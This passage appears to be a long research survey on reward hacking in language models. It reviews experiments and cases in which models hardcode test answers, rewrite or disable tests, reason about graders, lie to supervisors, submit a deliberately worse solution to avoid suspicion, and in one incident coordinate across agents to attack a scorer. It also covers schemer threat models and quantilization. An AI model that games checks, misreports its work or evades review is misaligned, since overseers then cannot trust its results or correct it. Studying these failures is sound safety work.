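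The set of policies whose proxy value is within some fixed distance of the maximum meets this condition, and so does the set of policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. The theorem therefore still applies if a developer considers only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

Finite sets of policies are an exception, and the deterministic policies form a finite set in the finite environments that Skalse and colleagues study. If a finite set contains two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the reward function towards another that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The two policies tie before their ranking reverses, and a tie doesn't count as a disagreement. Some infinite sets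 also allow unhackable pairs, if they leave out enough of the slight variations.

A guarantee against reward hacking may cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy. The proof does not cover the policies in between, and training that adjusts probabilities gradually will pass through many of them.

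The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends on the current state and action, but nothing about how a policy chooses its actions. To derive an actual failure from it, one must also assume a search that tends to raise the proxy and at some point moves from a better policy to a worse one with a higher score. An agent that wants a high score could carry out such a search, but so could gradient updates or selective breeding.

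The added assumption matters because some hackable pairs are harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy value and an enormous true value, so its existence would make the rewards hackable. But training would not start from such a policy and then abandon it.

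Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training does make the harmful move. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer. Their verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and rewards both equally. A hack therefore has no advantage over a correct answer, unlike hardcoding in the coding example.

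It can still take over. Take the simplest policy, with one adjustable number each for correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack, their equations imply that the log-odds of a hack against a correct response change at a rate proportional to

(p_H − p_G)(1 − p_H − p_G).

When the grader accepts both correct answers and hacks, whichever is more common at the start increases its share relative to the other. In a neural network, responses share parameters, which can change this result. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, for example if hacks have the same format as correct answers and are easier to produce.

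Moya and colleagues tested this in simulated problems where the policy makes a single choice in each situation. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 percent, correctness improved at first, then declined, and at 50 percent it declined throughout.

They then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. The model had first learned from a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of all its answers were correct. In other runs, they revealed the true correctness of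 a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction that pushed against the known hacks, and overall correctness reached 95.2 percent.

The correction needed this outside information because, as Moya and colleagues prove, the rewards, responses and updates recorded in training would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. The updates depend on what the verifier accepts, so they can't favour an honest answer over a hack just because it is honest.

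### Exploits that training never tries

As with the robot's lever, training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy tries. In the coding example, if the probability of hardcoding starts at 10 percent, it takes 166 attempts to reach 50 percent. It takes about 1,350 attempts from 1 percent and about 12,700 from 0.1 percent, and it never reaches 50 percent from zero. The delay also gives the policy time to get better at honest work. If practice raised the success rate of honest programs from 60 to 100 percent before the first hardcoded program appeared, the exploit would no longer have an advantage.

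In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's starting point matters. The model had to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle and the test that checked the solution were in separate files, and the model could edit both. It could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The experimenters checked every answer against the original puzzle but did not use the results in training.

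Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, though they had the same loophole. The experimenters then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2 percent. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to cheat in 80 to 90 percent of attempts.

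In a further experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share of cheats. Cheating took off later when the share was 5 percent than when it was 10 or 20 percent, as the two-action example would suggest. But Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after fine-tuning on data with 1.2 percent cheats, so a few examples are not always enough.

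The examples also influenced which exploit spread. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. This difference would be harder to explain if both models had just been looking for the easiest route to reward, though they also differed in size.

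Other researchers have found it hard to produce gaming on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned these exploits very slowly unless the experimenters asked them to look for some. A training run without gaming is therefore poor evidence that the grader is sound, since the policy may never have tried an exploit.

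A model can first arrive at an exploit by reasoning. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older models, sometimes gamed tasks after reflecting on their earlier attempts within a single context, with no training on such tasks. If a model thinks of an exploit this way during reinforcement learning, the reward can make the exploit a habit that no longer depends on that reasoning. Better reasoning therefore relaxes the exploration limit, because a policy that could not have found an elaborate exploit by chance may work one out, and training needs only a few such successes to start reinforcing it.

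### Correct answers that still teach gaming

In all of these cases, the grader rewarded the gaming. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and a collaborator, both mentored by Turner, found that gaming can also increase when training reinforces only honest answers (*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with one incorrect test, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for the incorrect one.

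The experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. It then special-cased in 28 percent of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered these with another language model. They also inspected the data by hand and found two or three special cases that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest answers with the reasoning that preceded them. The experimenters then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these answers and their reasoning.

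After fine-tuning, the model special-cased significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters left the instruction in the training prompts, special-casing fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the answers. It mentioned the tests in half of the 146 answers, included an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 percent. In one answer, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect expectations, then wrote the correct function anyway. Training on such an answer makes the honest program more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to think about workarounds, which may lead it to special-case the tests on another problem.

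The experimenters also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. This usually depends on the two models sharing the same origin, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates, but every model ended up with a higher rate than with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation. Several commenters asked for training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the cause more directly.

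The experiment is small, and the experimenters think the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models game their tests today. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. REINFORCE would make the same update for an answer with a reward of 1, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the model would produce its answers under the same prompt it trains on. The claim that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on dishonest ones rests on a doubtful comparison. A commenter pointed out that the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to special-case only when told to.

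Still, the increase in special-casing can't have come from selection for a higher score, because the training data contained no special-cased answers. Fine-tuning may have made the model more inclined to try to pass tests, but not by rewarding it for passing the faulty ones.

Turner counted the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Others replied that researchers had worried well before 2022 about policies that get high reward for the wrong reasons. A commenter also noted that it is easy to confuse reinforcing a model's written reasoning with reinforcing its internal computation. If a model reasons its way to a rewarded answer in writing, training will make that written reasoning more common, because the reasoning is part of the output. It's less certain that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the output, because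 an update could make the same words more likely in some other way. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning much more than the claim about internal computation.

Most current training on verifiable tasks checks only final answers, so it can reward a correct answer that comes with an unfaithful explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decision rules written as code, so that a program can check both a decision and the reason for it. A verifier that checked only the outcome chose wrongly between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation 50.4 percent of the time, no better than chance.

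*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why language models reach correct answers to science problems by shortcuts such as guessing an answer and checking it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a correct guess earns as much as a derivation. The paper does not claim to have shown that training causes the shortcuts, and proposes a controlled training experiment to test this.

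## Evidence on whether trained models aim at reward or at the grader

A coding model that hardcodes test answers may want reward, may want its work to look successful, or may have picked up the habit in training without wanting either. Hardcoding is evidence for one of these explanations over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If all three kinds of model hardcode on 90 percent of hard tasks, seeing a model do it doesn't help identify which kind it is.

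Experimenters therefore need situations in which these models would act differently. Suppose a model comes to believe that the grader has stopped running the tests and now rewards long variable names. A model that aims at reward should start lengthening its names. A model that aims to look successful has no reason to do so unless long names impress the reader, and one that hardcodes out of habit will probably continue. Controlling what the model believes is hard, since a capable model may suspect that being told about the change is a test.

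### Turner's test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they should do something to get a higher reward, but such a remark doesn't settle whether they aim at reward, because the same words and action can have different explanations. Turner's essay of December 2025 gives four. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems talk about reward. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake, which Turner predicted ordinary training would not produce.

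He therefore proposed a test based on choices, with three conditions. When a system has a clear choice between reward and completing the task, it must choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks. It must have learned this preference from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. It must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

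A model that always chose reward over the task but never tampered with anything would fail the test, even though reward would plainly be its target. A model that wanted reward only as a means to power could pass, because the test measures what a model chooses, not why. Turner made a separate prediction about the cause. Testing that prediction would require, for instance, repeating the result in a model that had never read about AI.

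### Experiments that encouraged the motive

Turner's main evidence for his prediction is an Anthropic experiment on older models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with loopholes, from flattering the user to more serious kinds of gaming. They then tested the models in a setting that training had not covered, where the models could edit their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

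That is a low rate for models that experimenters had been pushing towards tampering, and it is evidence against a strong general desire for reward. But a model that wanted reward might leave the function alone because it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to be caught. The few cases of tampering show that milder gaming can occasionally lead to an exploit that training never rewarded.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built a model that tried to get high ratings from reward models, to test whether auditors could discover this hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about how reward models rate responses, then trained it to hide them. For example, it was trained to believe that reward models rate recipes higher when they include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalize a certain feature of the programming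 language Kotlin.

The model went on to exploit biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Separate habits can't explain this, because a model that added chocolate to recipes only because it had been rewarded for doing so would have no reason to change its Kotlin code. This model had learned to act on its beliefs about reward models, whatever those beliefs were. The experiment shows that a language model can have such an aim, but the experiment fails Turner's second condition.

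*Diff Mining* later looked for traces of the hidden objective by examining how fine-tuning had changed the model's scores for possible next words. The words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". This analysis can reveal what training made a model attend to, but a model with 52 separate habits and no hidden objective might produce a similar list.

In another Anthropic study, from November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues examined reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Models that learned to hack their coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They misbehaved less when the training prompts said that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest that inoculation prompting works by reducing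 the difference between what developers intend and what they reward. They also cite later work in which inoculated models still generalized badly.

The reward favoured hacking with or without the permission, so reward alone can't explain why the models generalized differently. A model with permission can hack while following instructions, but a model without it learns that ignoring its developers' wishes is rewarded. In the experiment with correct labels, an instruction in the training prompt also changed what a model learned from the same answers. What a model learns from rewarded gaming apparently depends on how it understands what it is doing, so inferring its motive directly from the reward is unreliable.

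### Reasoning about graders during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) follows a large model through part of the ordinary reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model o3. This stage trained its capabilities and came before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes, as when a model solving a programming problem considers what hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

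Metagaming became more common during training, both in evaluations of the model's alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment evaluation samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over training, although the model had not trained on tasks of that type. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

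One of their comparisons is relevant to Turner's suggestion that a model may just be repeating talk about reward from its training text. They told the model that it was taking a test and would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold. In a second version, it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. Remarks about being evaluated became much more common over training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to score badly. A model that was repeating stock phrases should have used them about equally often in both versions.

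The reasoning evidently responds to incentives, but that doesn't make reward its purpose. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training throughout this period, so rewarded exploits don't explain why the model thought about graders more. Working out what a grader checks can also help with honest work, just as working out what an exam question requires helps a student. In a task where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, it reasoned more and more about reward but lied about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the model's reasoning does not directly show why it takes such actions.

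Safety training had uneven effects. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples between the end of this stage and the deployed o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Even the large improvement in the log task is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down what it thinks about its graders.

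Some evidence from inside models supports the second possibility. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading in those episodes. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. Fable 5 was therefore using information about the grader to earn reward, which the robot that bins cans could not do. But a model could use the same information to find out what its task requires.

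Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, once obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This fits a desire to look successful better than a desire for the highest possible score. However, a model that wanted only a high score might do the same if it expected to lose the score if caught.

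### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tried not to rely on written reasoning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimizer because it includes models that seek a grader's approval as a means to some other goal.

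The experimenters change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. They train one copy on documents in which OpenAI's automated grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users favour ordinary loops. They train another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then solve coding tasks, and the experimenters count how often each uses comprehensions. The documents describe only the preferences and never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

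They had a reason for describing two parties. In earlier trials, the documents gave the preferences of only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and started using comprehensions. Setting two parties against each other makes this inference much harder. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

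gap = logit R(grader wants them, users don't) − logit R(users want them, grader doesn't),

where logit means the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The preferences were left out of the prompt because capable models treat such prompts as tests. In one trial, a model wrote that it would side with the users because graders would reward that. Counting only how often models sided with users would have recorded this response as loyalty to users.

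To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the party a version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

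They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, which are copies of the model saved at successive points. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes. The growth was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

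Another comparison addresses learned shortcuts more directly. It uses two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the model's beliefs about the grader's criteria changed how often it used comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original and 15 points in the version that cheated.

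None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to write its lists differently because a grader preferred comprehensions. Training had apparently made gpt-oss-120b more inclined to satisfy graders' preferences, whatever they are. This is some of the best evidence that gaming can involve more than a collection of shortcuts. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 shows that two models can learn the same exploit but differ greatly in how much a grader's preferences influence them. It also fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more.

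### Choosing between the grader and the task

Little depends on which way a model writes a list, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more at stake. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and can then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

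A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. In log-odds, the gap was about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

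This experiment partly resembles Turner's test. If the grader rewards finishing the task, breaking the promise both completes the task and earns the reward. If the grader rewards honesty, keeping the promise earns the reward but leaves the task unfinished, and the late checkpoint refrained from breaking it 91 percent of the time. But a model may keep a promise because it made one, rather than to earn the reward. The early checkpoint, which paid much less attention to the grader, refrained 76 percent of the time under the same conditions. The late checkpoint also didn't try to influence the grader, so the result doesn't meet Turner's third condition.

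*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* presents a simpler conflict. The prompt instructs the model to give one answer but also contains a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. The whole task is to follow the instruction, so a model that follows the hint gives up the task for the reward. The late o3 checkpoint did this more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It decoded the hint even when it was written in an esoteric programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that doing so would be misaligned or would lead people to review its reasoning. In some cases its reasoning dismissed the threat of review as a bluff.

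This persistence is hard to explain if the model uses "reward" only loosely to mean doing well. But the wording of the instructions made a large difference, and the model may have treated the hint as the real point of a strange puzzle. One artificial prompt is also far less than the diverse tasks Turner asked for, and choosing a number does not affect the reward signal itself. Neither experiment meets Turner's test, though both come closer to it than the other recent experiments.

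### Habits and graded settings

Some of what models learn from reward looks much less flexible. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same when the model learns that it no longer serves any purpose, while flexible pursuit changes with the circumstances.

His example of a reflex is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, which he suspects began with lenient AI graders. When a user tells the model that its mannered phrases annoy him, it can explain accurately why they don't work on him, and then it uses them again. A model trying to please the user, or even just to look as if it had, would stop. His evidence comes from everyday use, but it is what one would expect from a learned shortcut.

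He also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet the model did his own work well, and he could not recall it cheating there. He suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks like something a grader will score, and otherwise behave much as users want.

One of the two researchers behind the metagaming study objected that models regularly game ordinary coding tasks too. nostalgebraist thought this was plausible and consistent with his view, since some ordinary tasks look graded. Another commenter thought the length of unsupervised work mattered more. He described telling a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, then returning hours later to find that it had disabled 15 of them and hardcoded answers for 10 others. Graded tasks are often long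 and unsupervised, so one can't tell from casual observation whether models game tasks because they look graded or because they involve long unsupervised work.

Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence against reward-seeking. As another commenter pointed out, developers also train models on realistic requests with graders that apply many criteria. A model that can't guess exactly what such a grader checks may score best by giving users what they want, even if it cares only about the score. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings, and claim only to have measured it in the settings they tested.

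### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence about agents' motives, though it was not a planned experiment. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

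A fixed habit cannot account for this. The agents worked towards a passing score for days, dividing up the work and changing their plans as they learned more. According to METR, they already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they mistakenly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. Much of what they did makes sense only given that belief. Højmark and colleagues had to create false beliefs about a grader to see whether behaviour would follow them, whereas these agents formed one on their own and acted on it.

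Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. This would be odd for an agent that wanted only a high score for itself, although some of these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. METR's conclusion about motives is also tentative because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

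The incident supports the view that a model can aim at a grader's output. It is weaker evidence about Turner's prediction, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose to complete it without reward. The score also wasn't necessarily a reward in the strict sense, since the agents were being evaluated, not trained. An agent that wants to pass whatever test it is given would behave the same way whether or not the result affected its training.

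### What training can select for

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* develops an earlier proposal by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris for predicting an AI's motives from which patterns of thought would cause their own survival through training. Several kinds of motive would meet this condition. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants long-term power and seeks reward so that it will be deployed. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that were rewarded in training, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering users.

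A reward-seeker, a kludge and a schemer would all hack a test when hacking is rewarded. Their motives matter for specification failure arguments because they would act differently in new circumstances. A more capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to secure its reward, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. A schemer might stop seeking reward once it had enough power.

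Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking itself. An AI might want high reward for the current episode (one attempt at a task), strong reinforcement for each action, or to be deployed by its developers, whatever reward it gets. These motives could give different results on Turner's test. An AI that wanted to be deployed would abandon a task to get reward if it expected the reward to help it get deployed, but would do the task if it thought the developers were looking for honest work.

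Which of these motives is most likely is still a matter of judgment. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders compares reward-seekers that care only about the current episode with those that have longer-term aims, and thinks that reinforcement learning favours the first kind. The second kind could still emerge if the model already leaned that way before training and the selection against them was weak. Anders also considers it moderately likely that they would learn to protect their aims from being trained away.

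The o3 experiments have not settled this either. Some people who saw the late checkpoint's reasoning thought it was seeking reward on the current episode, and found it less worrying for that reason. In the discussion of the toy environment, a commenter defended this reading on the grounds that a schemer would not give itself away by cheating so obviously. The reply was that the checkpoint had received only capabilities training, so it had no reason to think that looking misaligned would harm it. A schemer at that stage might well have learned to pursue reward every time. Researchers would normally try to settle the matter with a test of honesty, but this model reasons at such length about what its testers want that nearly any result is consistent with both reward seeking and scheming.

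## Satisficers, quantilizers and other limits on optimization

Developers who can't tell whether a model aims at reward might prefer a remedy that works either way. One candidate is mild optimization, any design that pursues a goal without pushing its score as high as possible. The grader is still flawed, so premise 1 of the general argument still holds, but the designer tries to make premise 2 false by preventing strong selection on the grader's scores. The best-of-n experiments give some reason for hope, because true value often rose for a while before it fell. It is hard to specify how much optimization is safe and what a system does when it optimizes less.

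### A threshold leaves behaviour undefined

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people often choose the first option they find that is good enough. In alignment research, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

In 2015 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this definition does little to constrain a satisficer's behavior. He imagined a satisficer that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could press the button and do nothing else, but it would also meet the threshold if it first sent out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese. A threshold on expected utility doesn't limit the agent to the minimum needed to reach it, though people tend to assume that a satisficer will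 do no more than that.

If any plan passes the threshold, the highest-scoring plan passes too, however dangerous it is. Whether a satisficer chooses that plan depends on how it searches. An agent that considers familiar plans first and stops at the first acceptable one will usually do something familiar. Its safety then comes from the search order, which the designer has to get right.

Suppose instead that the agent picks at random from the acceptable plans. If 1,000 of 10,000 plans reach the threshold, including five dangerous ones with scores near the top, the chance of a dangerous choice is 0.5 percent. If the designer raises the threshold until only ten plans pass, including those five, the chance is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem about keeping only plans above a threshold could describe this kind of satisficer. Under that theorem, when errors are heavy-tailed,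 a high enough threshold makes the agent's choices no better on average than picking at random from all the plans.

Turner and Baker had a similar worry about their diamond-making AI: a random plan scoring above a high threshold might still involve building a malign superintelligence. Capping the grader's scores at 1 would let some good plans reach the top score, but Turner and Baker expected many bad plans to reach it too.

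A satisficer gives up any value above its threshold that harmless plans could have achieved. Raising the threshold reduces this loss but makes extreme plans a larger share of those it accepts. A limited goal also does not ensure that an AI will use limited means. One critic of mild optimization observed that an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still come into conflict with people who would shut it down.

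### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise alternative, the quantilizer. It starts with a trusted base distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected utility under the flawed specification, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base might take.

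MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. Increasing the rate of another fatal illness would do this, and might score highly under an imperfect specification. But hardly anyone looking for a cure would try it, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely choose it.

Taylor's guarantee follows from a limit on how much more likely any action can become. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the top fraction get probability zero. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the others by q so that they add up to 1, with a smaller share for an action on the boundary. For every action, then,

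Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q,

which is the base's expected cost divided by q. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, so the bound covers harms that nobody anticipated.

For example, suppose that one base action in 10,000 is catastrophic. With q = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 percent. It reaches 1 percent if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top hundredth, where a specification failure argument would place them. With q = 0.0001, the upper limit rises to 100 percent, because the top fraction could consist entirely of catastrophic actions.

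A smaller q buys a higher score at a growing risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes true performance as the specification's score plus a hidden term, and assumes that this term lowers the base's performance by at most k on average. If the hidden term is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_Q[score] − k/q.

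The table works this out for normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, when k is 0.05.

| q | Average score | Highest average hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 5 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 | 50 | −16.3 |

Of these four values, 0.01 gives the best guarantee. If k were 1 instead of 0.05, the guarantee at 0.01 would fall to about −73, and the designer would do better with 0.1. Choosing q well therefore requires some idea of how much hidden harm the base already does.

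Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves higher expected utility under the same limit on expected harm relative to the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling comes close. An answer can be selected only if it is in the sample, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With normally distributed scores, it averages 2.51 standard deviations above the base mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

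Like best-of-n, quantilization can therefore fail badly when the base does the harmful thing too often. The earlier model hardcoded answers in 2 percent of its attempts and passed every test only in those attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, using this model as its base and ranking programs by the number of tests passed, would hardcode every time because hardcoded programs would fill the top 1 percent.

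### What the guarantee requires

Turner questions where a quantilizer's base and value of q would come from. If the base treats all possible plans as equally likely, he doubts that any fraction of it would consist mostly of plans that make lots of real diamonds. A base that imitates people avoids some of this trouble, but q may still include so many mediocre plans that the result is barely useful, or so few plans that all of them are harmful. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, no small q will work, and the designer would need a better specification.

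Quantilization also limits only how actions are selected from the base distribution. If that distribution comes from a language model that plans internally for a high score, the model's ordinary outputs already reflect that planning, and choosing among them more cautiously does not undo it.

The bound on a quantilizer's average hidden cost depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that one base action in 10,000 does hidden harm worth 1,000 points and another one in 10,000 does hidden good worth 1,000. These cancel, so the base's average hidden cost is zero. If the harmful action ranks in the top hundredth and the beneficial one doesn't, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average hidden cost of 10, which is more than any multiple of the base's average.

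The essay *when to use quantilization*, which covers the same theory as Carey's paper, works out what to do when the condition fails. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either full optimization or plain imitation has the better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. According to the essay, a fully general autonomous AI falls in the second case, because its actions could do enormous good or enormous harm. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's conditions.

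Quantilizers also become riskier over long tasks. If a quantilizer takes a 1 percent risk of catastrophe on each of 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. The problem is worse for harm that takes several coordinated steps. Suppose a harmful scheme has three steps and the base takes each with probability one in 1,000, and so completes all three one time in a billion. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q = 0.01 may take each step one time in ten. It would then complete the scheme one time in 1,000, a million times as often as the base.

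Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the original bound, so the scheme's probability is at most one in ten million. But it performs much worse. In a task of 100 steps with independent scores, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, choosing each step from its top hundredth gives a total of about 267 points. The totals of whole plans have a standard deviation of only 10, so choosing a plan from the top hundredth gives about 27.

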